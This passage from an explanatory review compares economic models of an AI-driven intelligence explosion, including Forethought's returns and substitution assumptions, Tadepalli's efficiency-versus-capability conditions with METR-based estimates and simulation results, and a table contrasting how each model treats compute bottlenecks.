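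They also assume that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, it drops below one a sixth of the way there, so in the middle case progress stops accelerating after software has become roughly 100 times as efficient. The limits are guesses, based partly on the idea that AI training may need 100 to a million times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, and partly on how far human learning might fall short of the best possible method.

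The elasticity of substitution (σ) affects this forecast more than any of the four numbers. With labour's share at 0.5 and σ at 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of research. That is the lowest speed-up in Forethought's range, and labour's control coefficient would be close to zero by the time the company reached it. The company then couldn't make three years of progress in one year, let alone ten. Davidson and Houlden describe σ = 1 as an important assumption, but they don't vary it in the simulation.

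### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Forethought treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace an outstanding researcher. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. In the model, the supply of human researchers and chips is fixed, and the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

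AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still do limit the overall speedup. For example, if AI could do half of the tasks infinitely fast, research would be only about six times as productive. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. With 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of 3,000 more, total effort can't exceed that of 4,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do.

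The model has a separate condition for each, and acceleration requires both to be above one:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here *g*ᵥ is the growth rate of efficiency, *g*ₐ is the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and *g*ᵣ is the growth rate of research effort. To estimate *g*ₐ, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI completes half of the time, with length measured in human working time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work people still do. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to software and leaves out the rest, which came from more compute.

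The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the capability condition held in 85% of simulations, the efficiency condition in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the efficiency growth rate differ by a factor of more than ten.

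The four models make very different assumptions about what could hold research back:

| Model | Supply of compute | Treatment of bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Fixed in the calibration | A shortage of any input weakens the loop, by an amount they leave to measurement |
| Davidson and colleagues | Can grow as output pays for more | Fast enough automation overcomes them |
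| Forethought | Fixed | Labour can partly replace experiment compute without limit, but software has a ceiling |
| Tadepalli | Fixed, and used only to run AI researchers | Human-only tasks hold back the rest, and experiments need no compute |

Tadepalli acknowledges that leaving out experiment compute is a serious limitation. A rough way to include it is to give it Greenblatt's coefficient of 0.45 and assume that it grew 3.3-fold a year in the past, like the world's AI computing capacity, but stays fixed from now on. The capability condition then falls from 3.45 to about 1.6 and still holds, but the efficiency condition falls from 1.07 to about 0.5 and fails. To bring the efficiency condition back to one, AI would have to become about six times as efficient every year, compared with 2.5 times in Tadepalli's central estimate.
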